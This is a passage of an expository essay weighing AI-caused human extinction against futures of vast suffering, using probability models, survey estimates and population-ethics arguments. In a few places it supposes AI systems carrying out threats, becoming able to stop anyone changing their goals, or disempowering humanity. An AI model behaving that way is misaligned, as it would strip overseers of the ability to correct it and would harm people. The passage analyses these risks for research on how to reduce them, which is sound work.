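| **3** | 0.996 | 0.0996 | 0.0040 |
| **100** | 0.888 | 0.0888 | 0.1010 |

Removing the extinction risk is worth about 64 times as much as removing the risk of misery if the weight is 0.567, and 25 times as much if the weight is 3. If the weight is 100, removing the risk of misery is worth 14 per cent more than removing the extinction risk.

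These weights have different units, so they don't measure the same quantity. The 0.567 is the number of healthy years that cancel out one year in the worst illness the EQ-5D can describe. The 3 is the number of people in constant bliss for each person in torment. The 100 is the number of generally happy people for each person who generally suffers, and it probably also reflects a reluctance to be the one who creates the sufferers.

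The model sets the value of the good future at 1, so every weight must be measured against the kind of life people lead in that future. If a year of bliss is worth five ordinary healthy years and people in the good future are merely healthy, the weight of 3 becomes 15. If they live in bliss, it stays at 3, but the weight of 0.567 falls to 0.11. This difference doesn't change which risk comes first when the break-even weight is 89, because all these weights are below it. It does if the chance of misery is 1 per cent, because the break-even weight is then 8, which lies between 3 and 15.

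### Populations of different sizes

The miserable future might have a smaller or larger population than the good one. A dictatorship confined to Earth might rule ten billion people at a time, while a flourishing civilisation that had settled other planets might have thousands of times as many. But *S-risks*, a page by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that a dictatorship could develop the technology to settle space. A civilisation that used conscious programs as cheap labour might also create far more of them than there would be happy people in a kinder civilisation.

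If the miserable future contains k times as many life years as the good one, its value is −kw instead of −w. Survival is then not worth having if r exceeds 1/(1 + kw). The table shows this limit for three values of k.

| Badness weight (w) | Miserable future a thousandth of the size | Same size | Miserable future 100 times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.567** | 99.9% | 64% | 1.7% |
| **3** | 99.7% | 25% | 0.33% |
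| **100** | 91% | 1% | 0.01% |

If the miserable future is a thousandth of the size of the good one, survival is a good bet even for someone with a weight of 100, as long as the chance of misery is below 91 per cent. If it is 100 times the size, survival is a bad bet even at the mild British weight of 0.567 once the chance of misery passes 1.7 per cent. Relative size can therefore matter as much as the entire disagreement between the surveys. People who have never thought about population size may disagree about priorities because they are imagining miserable futures of very different sizes.

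Misery can also be part of a good future. If a fraction f of the people in it are miserable and the rest flourish, its value is 1 − f(1 + w), which is the formula for V with f in place of r. So in the model, a future in which 1 per cent of people are certain to be miserable is exactly as bad as a 1 per cent chance that everyone is. For someone with a weight of 3, that misery lowers the future's value by 4 per cent. For someone with a weight of 100, it makes the future slightly worse than extinction.

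### The N-ratio and the E-ratio

David Althaus, one of the two people who proposed treating s-risks as a separate category, suggests comparing the risks with two ratios. A person's *N-ratio* is how much more important they think it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. Their *E-ratio* is how much more good than bad they expect the future to contain. Someone with an N-ratio of 100 to 1 and an E-ratio of 1,000 to 1 cares a hundred times as much about suffering as about happiness, but expects a thousand times as much happiness as suffering.

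Althaus argues that a person should favour work that mainly reduces extinction risk if the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, and work that reduces s-risks or otherwise makes the future better without making it more likely if the N-ratio is larger. The bigger the gap between the ratios, the stronger this preference should be.

In the three-outcome model, the N-ratio is w. The E-ratio is (1 − r)/r if the good and miserable futures are the same size, and (1 − r)/(rk) if they aren't. V is therefore positive whenever the E-ratio is larger than the N-ratio. If the futures are the same size and 1 per cent of surviving futures are miserable, the E-ratio is 99, so survival stops being worth having when w reaches 99.

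In the model, comparing the two ratios determines whether survival is valuable, but which risk to work on also depends on how large each risk is. With the illustrative chances of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the E-ratio is 899. A person with an N-ratio of 100 is well below that, but would still gain slightly more from removing the risk of misery than the risk of extinction. Althaus calls comparing the ratios simplistic and lists other considerations, including how tractable and neglected each problem is.

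A difference in intensity can go into either ratio, but not both. Suppose r is 1 per cent, torment is twenty times as intense as ordinary happiness, and a person gives suffering 1.5 times the weight of equally intense happiness. They could count the extra intensity as more suffering, which gives an E-ratio of about 5 and an N-ratio of 1.5, or as part of how much each miserable life matters, which gives an E-ratio of 99 and an N-ratio of 30. The E-ratio is 3.3 times the N-ratio in both cases. If they counted the intensity twice, they would compare an E-ratio of about 5 with an N-ratio of 30 and wrongly conclude that survival was not worth having.

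Two people can have different E-ratios without disagreeing about any fact. Althaus imagines a utilitarian who expects a thousand times as much pleasure as suffering, and an AI that wants paperclips, hates spam emails and expects ten spam emails for every paperclip. Both may expect the same future. He also doubts that one N-ratio can cover every kind of suffering. A person might want many years of flourishing in return for a minute of torture but accept a week of depression for a single hour of flourishing. A future of despair would then need a different N-ratio from a future of torture.

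### Estimates of AI-caused extinction

Most published estimates of how likely AI is to cause extinction also include other outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Different groups answered three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

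| Cause and period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Future AI advances** | 5% | 16.2% |
| **Future AI advances, within 100 years** | 5% | 14.4% |
| **Human inability to control future advanced AI** | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could have this result, so the figures in the last row should be no higher than those in the first. The answers are evidently rough. Grace and colleagues also cite research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked. People gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of some other unlikely events.

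A bigger problem for the model is that the 5 per cent covers disempowerment as well as extinction. A disempowered humanity would still be alive, and its future could be pleasant, dull or wretched. Using the 5 per cent as the chance of extinction would count some of these futures as empty, including any in which people live in misery. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting for leaders in existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of them put extinction alone below 10 per cent and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. People at such a meeting are also probably more worried than AI researchers in general.

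Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" has the same ambiguity when people in the industry quote their "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Some mean extinction, while others use a broader definition.

Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament separately estimated the risk of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause this by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave 12 per cent and the median superforecaster about 2 per cent.

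The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts for catastrophes of that size, from a survey in May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent. If progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, the median for extinction was between a sixth and a quarter of the median for catastrophe. At that ratio, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would imply roughly a 2 per cent chance of extinction, but the ratio may have changed since then.

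AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of researchers, ran another round in 2024 but had not yet released the results when it published its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question about extinction or disempowerment that Grace and colleagues had used. The models learned from human writing, which includes many human estimates, so their answers are not independent evidence.

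### How likely misery is by comparison

Estimates for miserable futures are much scarcer. Grace and colleagues didn't ask about them separately, but they did ask how likely it was that the long-run effect of highly capable AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", a category that could include vast suffering. The median was 5 per cent, about the same as for extinction or disempowerment. Respondents may have given other terrible outcomes little weight, but many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a 0.1 per cent chance of misery wouldn't show up in their answers.

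Another of their questions comes a little closer. Seventy-three per cent of respondents thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The question combined how likely this is with how bad it would be, so the answer can't be turned into a probability. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 at about 25 per cent. That would make a lasting tyranny easier to imagine, but authoritarian governments can fall, and living under one is not usually worse than death.

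Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made an early comparison of human extinction and human suffering in 2011, when an interviewer asked him how likely badly designed AI was to cause either. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He considered prolonged suffering "quite unlikely".

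Others have reached similar conclusions without giving figures. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, and cites this as one reason to focus on extinction. It adds that too few people have studied s-risks for anyone to be confident. DiGiovanni also considers the worst s-risks less likely than extinction.

The probability depends heavily on how such futures are defined. The low probabilities apply to futures so bad that extinction would be better. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, potentially far more than there has been on Earth so far, because many more individuals may exist. Much of that suffering could occur in futures that are good overall.

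The main argument that such a future is unlikely is that hardly anyone wants it. People and other agents mostly pursue what they value and avoid suffering, so a civilisation with great power will probably use it to make life better. Unlike vast happiness, which can come about because people aim for it, vast suffering usually requires something to go wrong in a particular way. DiGiovanni acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of s-risks.

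But people can cause suffering without aiming to. Slaveholders mostly wanted labour, and factory farms exist to produce cheap food. DiGiovanni reports that the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. If conscious software proved useful but took extra effort to make happy, its owners might not make that effort. DiGiovanni also argues that a flourishing future needs many conditions to hold at once, whereas a great increase in suffering might need only a few.

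Some people want others to suffer, usually as punishment. AI systems with conflicting goals might threaten to cause suffering to get their way, and sometimes carry out the threat. A simple mistake could also reverse an AI's goals. DiGiovanni gives a small example from OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

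Each of these routes may be unlikely, but their probabilities add up. If ten independent routes each have a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 per cent. People tend to underestimate this kind of combined chance. But adding up routes can also mislead, because anyone can make the total larger by imagining more of them.

One writer on suffering-focused priorities estimates, very roughly, that s-risks should come first for anyone who gives the worst suffering at least 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as much weight as the best happiness. If survival stops being worthwhile at that same weight, and good and miserable futures are the same size, the estimate implies that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of surviving futures are miserable. The writer warns against relying on such numbers.

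So the illustrative 0.1 per cent is a reasonable guess for the chance of misery, but 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent are hard to rule out. Across that range, with a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the break-even weight could be anywhere from 8 to about 900. The chance of extinction is also uncertain. If it were only 0.38 per cent, as the median superforecaster thought, and the chance of misery stayed at 0.1 per cent, the break-even weight would be 2.8. But someone that sceptical about AI causing extinction would probably think misery less likely too.

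### Where an extra person would achieve most

People can seldom eliminate a risk, so someone choosing what to work on needs to know how much their own effort would reduce it. Two further quantities help to estimate this. One is tractability, or how much extra effort helps to solve a problem. 80,000 Hours measures it as the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. That share might be 10 per cent or more for an easy problem and 1 per cent for a hard one.

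The other is neglectedness, how little effort a problem already receives. It matters because doubling a small effort takes fewer people than doubling a large one. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which aim to give AI systems the intended goals and to keep them in check. 80,000 Hours' page on s-risks estimates that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on those risks.

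Suppose 1,000 people work on AI-caused extinction and 50 on s-risks. The gain from adding one person to either group is roughly the gain from eliminating the whole risk, multiplied by the share of the risk that doubling the group would eliminate, and divided by the group's current size. The table shows the break-even weight calculated this way, again assuming a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of misery.

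| Share of s-risks that a doubling would solve, compared with extinction risk | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| **The same** | 4 |
| **A tenth** | 46 |
| **A hundredth** | 320 |

Neglectedness alone lowers the break-even weight from 89 to 4, which is close to the ratio the American participants gave. But the result depends on who counts as working on s-risks. As DiGiovanni points out, a problem is less neglected than it looks if people with other aims are helping to solve it. If a tenth of the 1,000 alignment and control researchers were also reducing s-risks, 150 people would be working on them, and the break-even weight would rise to about 14.

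Nobody has measured how tractable s-risks are, but DiGiovanni gives some reasons they may be easier to reduce than extinction risk. Making sure that an AI never has the goal of disempowering humans may require solving the whole alignment problem, while preventing the worst outcomes might require only rough control over a few of its tendencies, such as a willingness to carry out threats. Keeping cruel people away from power may also be easier than predicting how a superhuman AI will behave, because people are more familiar.

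However, s-risks may depend on events so far ahead that nobody can tell which actions raise or lower the risk. DiGiovanni proposes looking for points in the near future when the world could enter a state that lasts for a very long time, such as when an AI becomes able to prevent anyone from changing its goals. People would then need to predict events only up to that point. They would still have to work out which lasting states are likely to lead to vast suffering, which may be the hardest part.

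### Work that affects both risks

The model so far assumes that people can change each risk without affecting the other. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* describes a lottery in which s-risks are among the possible outcomes. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, while reducing s-risks makes the average ticket more valuable. In the model, the average ticket is worth V, so reducing s-risks raises V and with it the value of preventing extinction.

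However, the futures that a particular project rescues from extinction may not be average, so what matters is how many of those futures will be miserable. Alignment research could prevent a great deal of suffering, because an AI with humane goals would avoid causing it. But DiGiovanni warns of near misses, in which an almost aligned AI might create vast numbers of minds and get their well-being badly wrong. An AI with no interest in conscious beings has little reason to concern itself with suffering. Successful alignment could also give a cruel ruler a more obedient tool. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that alignment research reliably reduces s-risks.

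Suppose an alignment project saves some futures from extinction, and 2 per cent of them turn out to be miserable. The project does harm overall if the weight w is above 49. With the illustrative chances, only about 0.1 per cent of all surviving futures are miserable, so survival in general is worth having up to a w of 899. Someone who sets w at 100 could therefore be glad that humanity survives and still have reason to oppose that project.

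Other work has a better chance of reducing both risks. DiGiovanni recommends research on preventing destructive conflicts between AI systems. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* suggests promoting cooperation more widely and creating safeguards against malevolent leaders. It also argues that risk factors worsen each other, as in medicine, so keeping many of them fairly low may achieve more than eliminating one.

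A project that removes a tenth of each risk would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent and the chance of misery from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent. For someone with a weight of 3, about 96 per cent of the project's value comes from preventing extinction. For someone with a weight of 100, slightly more than half comes from preventing misery. A few of the futures in which it prevents extinction will be miserable, but it prevents about nine times as many miserable futures as it adds. The project makes a good future more likely and a miserable one less likely, so it is worth doing at every weight, including those at which preventing extinction alone is not.

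## Ethical positions that change the ranking

The three-outcome model adds up well-being across people, gives misery a finite weight and multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Philosophers dispute all three steps, so two people who agree on every probability can still rank the risks differently.

### Equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out

The symmetric total view is the version of total utilitarianism on which an hour of suffering cancels out an hour of equally intense happiness. It counts every life equally, so the size of the future matters greatly. If the worst suffering is as intense as the best happiness, a year of torment cancels out a year of bliss. With illustrative risks of 10 per cent for extinction and 0.1 per cent for misery, removing the extinction risk is then worth about fifty times as much as removing the misery risk.

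This ranking assumes that survivors can expect a good future. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that they probably can, because hardly anyone seeks bad outcomes for their own sake. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, notes that others expect a good future by extrapolating from the rise in average human well-being over the past thousand years. He adds that the well-being of livestock has plummeted, which is a worrying precedent if most future minds aren't human.

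Even someone optimistic about the future need not rank extinction first among AI risks. In his 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that most surviving civilisations may fall far short of what they could achieve. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but survivors achieve on average a tenth of the possible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value from 0.08 to 0.10. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large. Most of that gain could come from making mediocre futures excellent, so on a symmetric view this work may matter more than preventing either extinction or torment, provided there is a way to do it.

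Critics object that enough happiness could then make up for any amount of torture. They often cite Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked up in filth and misery. Some citizens walk away when they find out, and many readers sympathise. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child, not judging that the city's happiness doesn't outweigh the suffering. Leaving doesn't help the child, after all. He then imagines a child suffering in a distant country for unrelated reasons, whom the city could rescue only by destroying its own happiness. In this case, he no longer feels that the rescue must go ahead.

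The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that the child's misery is far milder than the worst suffering possible, and that destroying a city involves evils besides the loss of happiness. It suggests asking instead whether it would be good to create the city and the child from nothing.

### No amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering

Lexical views rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. In the version Mogensen examines, some lives contain so much torture that no number of happy lives can make up for adding even one, which gives each such life an infinite badness weight. If survival leads to a single life of this kind and extinction doesn't, survival is the worse outcome, however well everyone else lives.

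Mogensen derives this view from two premises that many people find plausible:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. Any number of good lives can be outweighed by enough lives that are only just not worth living.

The first premise also applies to a single tortured life. If one tortured life were no worse than a million mildly bad ones, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten quadrillion mildly bad ones, which contradicts the premise. By the second premise, however many good lives there are, enough mildly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives put together, so it outweighs the good lives too.

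The proof assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "better than" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking. Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion, mainly because it seems to make extinction desirable. Even without the assumption that any two populations can be compared, it would still follow that wiping out all sentient life is no worse than a future with enough tortured lives in it, however blissful the other lives are.

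A more effective response is to reject the first premise and accept that a vast number of mildly bad lives can be worse than ten billion tortured ones. Another response is to reject the second premise by giving each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for lesser pleasures and pains. We add up each score separately and compare the totals for deep goods first. One life at (1, 0) and a million at (0, −1) total (1, −1,000,000), which is better than no lives at all because the first number is positive. Torture would presumably give a life a negative first score, so enough deeply good lives could outweigh it.

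Lexical views have difficulty handling small probabilities. Suppose a new technology would let ten billion people flourish but carries a one-in-a-trillion chance that one person will be tortured for life. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three possible responses to cases like this, each with a serious problem. Someone who refuses every such risk could hardly do anything, since almost any action might lead to torture. If the lexical rule applies only when torture is certain, it will almost never apply. The third response is to ignore risks below some threshold, but small risks add up. If the threshold is one in a million, a million independent decisions that each fall just below it carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one tortured life.

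In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith defends ignoring some risks, but would choose them by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable. This may help with everyday decisions, but it helps less when considering the whole future, where torture is neither abnormal nor improbable. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. With that many people, the expected number of tortured lives is below one only if each person's chance of such a life is less than one in 10²⁸.

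Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, recommends comparing expected amounts of extreme suffering. In his example, we can help either a billion small animals, each with a 10 per cent chance of being able to suffer extremely, or a million larger ones, each with a 51 per cent chance. The expected numbers of animals able to suffer extremely are 100 million and 510,000, so the small animals come first, although each of them probably can't suffer in this way. Because nearly every being has some chance of extreme suffering, priorities shift gradually as the probabilities change, without a jump at a threshold.

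This makes a lexical view usable, but it doesn't give happiness any more weight. If the technology raises the expected number of tortured lives by a trillionth, it still makes things worse on such a view. Vinding can say that doing without the technology also carries some risk of torture, so the decision depends on which option carries less.

Another criticism is that lexical intuitions come from scope neglect, our poor grasp of very large numbers. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* argues that scope neglect doesn't necessarily make people underrate many mild discomforts relative to extreme suffering. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle how reliable the intuitions are.

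### Happy lives add less and less

On some views, each additional happy life adds less value than the one before, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the last. Someone who holds such a view can accept that happiness outweighs suffering in a small population but deny that it does in a vast one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* traces the idea to Thomas Hurka and Derek Parfit. Hurka argued in 1983 that happy lives plausibly have diminishing value, and later seemed sympathetic to the idea that the badness of suffering diminishes less or not at all. Parfit wrote in 1984 that "the badness of extra suffering never declines", and found it more plausible that the value of extra happiness does.

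A simple formula shows how strongly this affects the ranking. Suppose N happy lives are worth CN/(C + N), which rises with N but never reaches C, and N miserable lives are worth −N. The miserable future is then 1 + N/C times as far below zero as the happy one is above it. If C is a trillion, this ratio is 1.01 for ten billion people, so happiness and misery are almost symmetrical, but it is about 10,000 for ten quadrillion. Given the same illustrative chances as before, preventing misery comes first once the population passes about 88 trillion, and survival stops being worth having at about 900 trillion.

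This is the reverse of the symmetric total view, on which a bigger future strengthens the case for survival. A mixed future also gets worse as it grows. Imagine a planet of ten billion people, one in 10,000 of whom is miserable. By the formula, the happy lives are worth about 9.9 billion and the misery subtracts one million, so the planet is very good. On a hundred million identical planets, the happy lives would be worth just under one trillion and the misery would subtract 100 trillion, so together the planets would be far worse than nothing, even though each is good by itself.

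Parfit eventually rejected the view because of its implications. A defender could accept this implication and reply that the symmetric total view also has an unwelcome one, since it allows the number of people in agony to grow without limit as long as the happy population grows too.

It is harder to explain why distant people should affect a life's value. If the value of a happy life depends on how many others there have been, we need to know about past civilisations, and perhaps alien ones, before deciding whether to have children. Parfit thought it absurd that research on ancient Egypt could be relevant to that decision. Mogensen considers this a significant drawback but suggests it is very hard to avoid completely, because theories of how to choose under uncertainty have similar problems.

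### Missing people lose nothing

The *procreation asymmetry* is the view that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. On person-affecting versions of this view, the happy people who never exist because of extinction lose nothing.

In its simplest form, the view limits how bad extinction can be. If eight billion people each lost 40 healthy years, the total loss would be 320 billion years, however long humanity would otherwise have lasted. The harm from a miserable future, however, grows with every generation. At the illustrative chances, the expected loss from extinction is 32 billion healthy years. A miserable regime with ten billion subjects would have to last about 5,600 years to match that at the new UK badness weight of 0.567, or about 1,100 years at a weight of 3. So the asymmetry doesn't automatically put s-risks first. A regime that collapsed after a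 century would rank below extinction at either weight.

Nils Holtug raises a more basic objection, which Mogensen discusses. Among billions of future people, a few will surely be miserable. If misery counts against creating a person but happiness doesn't count in favor, humanity should stop having children, even if nearly everyone would flourish.

Mogensen thinks this argument fails because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Suppose we could add two people to the world, each with a lifetime well-being of 1. The asymmetry implies that this wouldn't make the world worse. It would be better if one of them had 5 and the other −1 instead, since the gain is larger than the loss. So adding a person at 5 and a person at −1 can't make the world worse than adding nobody, even though one of the lives is not worth living.

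A similar argument counts against David Benatar's claim that coming into existence is always a harm because every life contains some pain. Benatar accepts that a life of mild pleasure with no pain is no worse than never existing. A life with great happiness and a little pain seems better than that life, so it can't be worse than never existing either.

The drawback of the reply to Holtug is that it relies on what Broome calls greedy neutrality. If adding happy people can cancel out something bad, it can also cancel out something good, such as the survival of humanity's culture and shared projects. The view then does not clearly imply that survival is better than extinction, even if every future life is well worth living. It still implies that a future in which everyone is miserable is worse than an empty one.

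### Extra caution about the worst outcome

The four positions so far concern what makes an outcome good or bad. Pettigrew accepts the symmetric total view for the sake of argument and questions whether we should weight values only by their probabilities. Many people would take 49 units of something they value over an even chance of 100 units or nothing, although the gamble's expected value is 50. Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory* allows this preference by giving more weight to a gamble's worse outcomes.

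In Pettigrew's model, humanity's possible futures are a billion years of extraordinary happiness (worth 10¹⁹), a mediocre future (10¹¹), early extinction (10⁴) and a billion years of misery (−10¹⁹). He puts the chance of the long happy future at one in 100,000 and of the long miserable one at one in ten million. By ordinary expected value, preventing extinction is worthwhile, because survival is a hundred times as likely to lead to the long happy future as to the long miserable one.

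Buchak's theory transforms the probabilities with a function R. The weight of an outcome is R(the chance of doing at least that well) minus R(the chance of doing better). If R(p) = p^1.5, a person would rather have 36 for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing. That is only moderately cautious, but it drastically changes the weights of the extreme outcomes.

| Future | Ordinary weight | Risk-averse weight |
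|---|---|---|
| **Long and happy** | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| **Long and miserable** | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so a project that hastened extinction would rank above one that prevented it. Pettigrew finds that this result holds whatever the chance of extinction, but other changes can reverse it. At this level of caution, preventing extinction ranks higher if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable. It can also rank higher if the projects improve survivors' prospects as well as changing the chance of extinction. He is agnostic about the conclusion and expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject the symmetric view or the idea that we should always aim for the best consequences.

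He also argues that even people who aren't cautious themselves should choose cautiously for others. If three of eight roped-together hikers would rather turn back than risk serious injury, he thinks their leader should turn back. Future people will probably include many who dislike risk, so we should be cautious on their behalf.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, doubt that this reasoning extends to future people. The hikers' leader may simply have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. Our choices also affect who will exist and how they feel about risk. Suppose a woman can have a child now or a different child later. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly be satisfied and would grow up adventurous.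 Caution favours the certain outcome and adventurousness favours the gamble, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other.

Their main reply applies even if extreme caution is justified. Someone who wants to avoid a miserable future can work on its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, which makes better futures more likely rather than extinction. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, this is better whatever one's attitude to risk. Pettigrew imagines a pro-extinction charity that raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, which lowers the chance of a miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A project that prevented misery directly could match that by removing only a hundred-thousandth of the risk of a miserable future.

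A defender might answer that extinction permanently removes threats such as tyranny, which could otherwise return. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh respond that people are very unlikely to go extinct by choice, and that violent or reckless attempts to cause extinction could leave survivors in a more miserable world. Advanced AI, for instance, might disempower humanity without killing everyone.

They also show that avoiding risk isn't the same as avoiding suffering. Suppose our planet and another each face a 30 per cent chance of dystopia, worth −100, and a 70 per cent chance of utopia, worth 100. A cautious person whose R(p) is p² would rather both planets were empty. If humanity waits before going extinct, it has an even chance of developing the means to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Going extinct now scores −2, while waiting scores −15.5. Under Buchak's theory, this person should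 therefore prefer immediate extinction, even though waiting might give them an option they would want to use.

### What public opinion can support

Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that preventing the worst futures has democratic support. He relies on the 2022 experiments, which found that people are more sensitive to the scale of suffering than to the scale of happiness. If representative governments shared this asymmetry, he reasons, they would care more about preventing a vast miserable population than about creating a vast happy one. He doesn't claim that the priority is right because it is popular, and he acknowledges that the experiments didn't test astronomically large populations and that some participants may have worried about overpopulation.

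The overpopulation worry doesn't explain the whole asymmetry, but the size of the asymmetry is very uncertain because the answers shift so much with the wording of the question. Most participants had probably never considered such choices, so a government that followed their first answers would be letting the wording of a questionnaire shape its policy.

The same instability weakens MacAskill's appeal to public opinion. But Vinding's comparison also leaves out extinction. People can care more about preventing misery than about creating happy people and still be horrified by the end of humanity, so the surveys don't show that the public would put s-risks first. A better test would let people hear the arguments and then choose directly between reducing s-risks and reducing extinction risk.

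### Moral uncertainty and cooperation

If someone is unsure which position is right and averages their verdicts, the ranking can depend on how the positions are put on a common scale. Suppose a person gives a 70 per cent chance to a view on which the badness weight is 1 and a 30 per cent chance to one on which it is 1,000. If a good year is worth 1 on both views, the average weight is about 301, well above the illustrative break-even weight of 89, so preventing misery comes first. If instead a miserable year is worth −1 on both views, a good year is worth 1 on the first and 0.001 on the second, or 0.7003 on average. The weight is then about 1.4, and preventing extinction comes first.

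The two views don't determine which unit to hold fixed. If good years are held fixed, even a tiny chance that a lexical view is right makes the average weight infinite. Dividing effort roughly in proportion to one's confidence in each view avoids this, but it is a compromise that leaves the underlying question unanswered. Uncertainty is also a reason against irreversible acts, because a civilisation that survives can still revise its ethical views, at least if no regime has locked in its values.

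Suffering-focused views don't generally recommend causing extinction, which would be irreversible, even if they rank an empty world above a miserable one. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that a lexical view about happiness and suffering doesn't settle how bad it is to kill people, violate their rights, or frustrate their wish to live. Someone can believe both that no amount of happiness outweighs torture and that killing billions of people is comparably terrible. They can also believe that some acts are wrong even if they lead to better outcomes. The Center does question whether extinction would be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children, but nobody is killed in that scenario.

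There are also practical reasons not to cause human extinction, which could increase suffering overall. Humanity might one day reduce the suffering of wild animals, which would continue without us. Sentient life could evolve again after a catastrophe, with nobody able to help it, or another civilisation might cause more suffering in our place. Attempts to cause extinction would also turn almost everyone against the people who care most about s-risks, who will need help from governments and AI developers to prevent them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a chapter on why altruists should be cooperative.

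People who hold any of the five positions can cooperate because they all consider a future in which everyone flourishes better than one of universal misery. They disagree about how much better it is and what else is worth giving up for it. Those who prioritise preventing extinction could favour AI safety projects that also guard against cruelty and tyranny, even if this makes the work somewhat slower. In return, those who prioritise reducing suffering could support efforts to keep humanity alive, and reserve their criticism for projects that would save it only for a future likely to be miserable.
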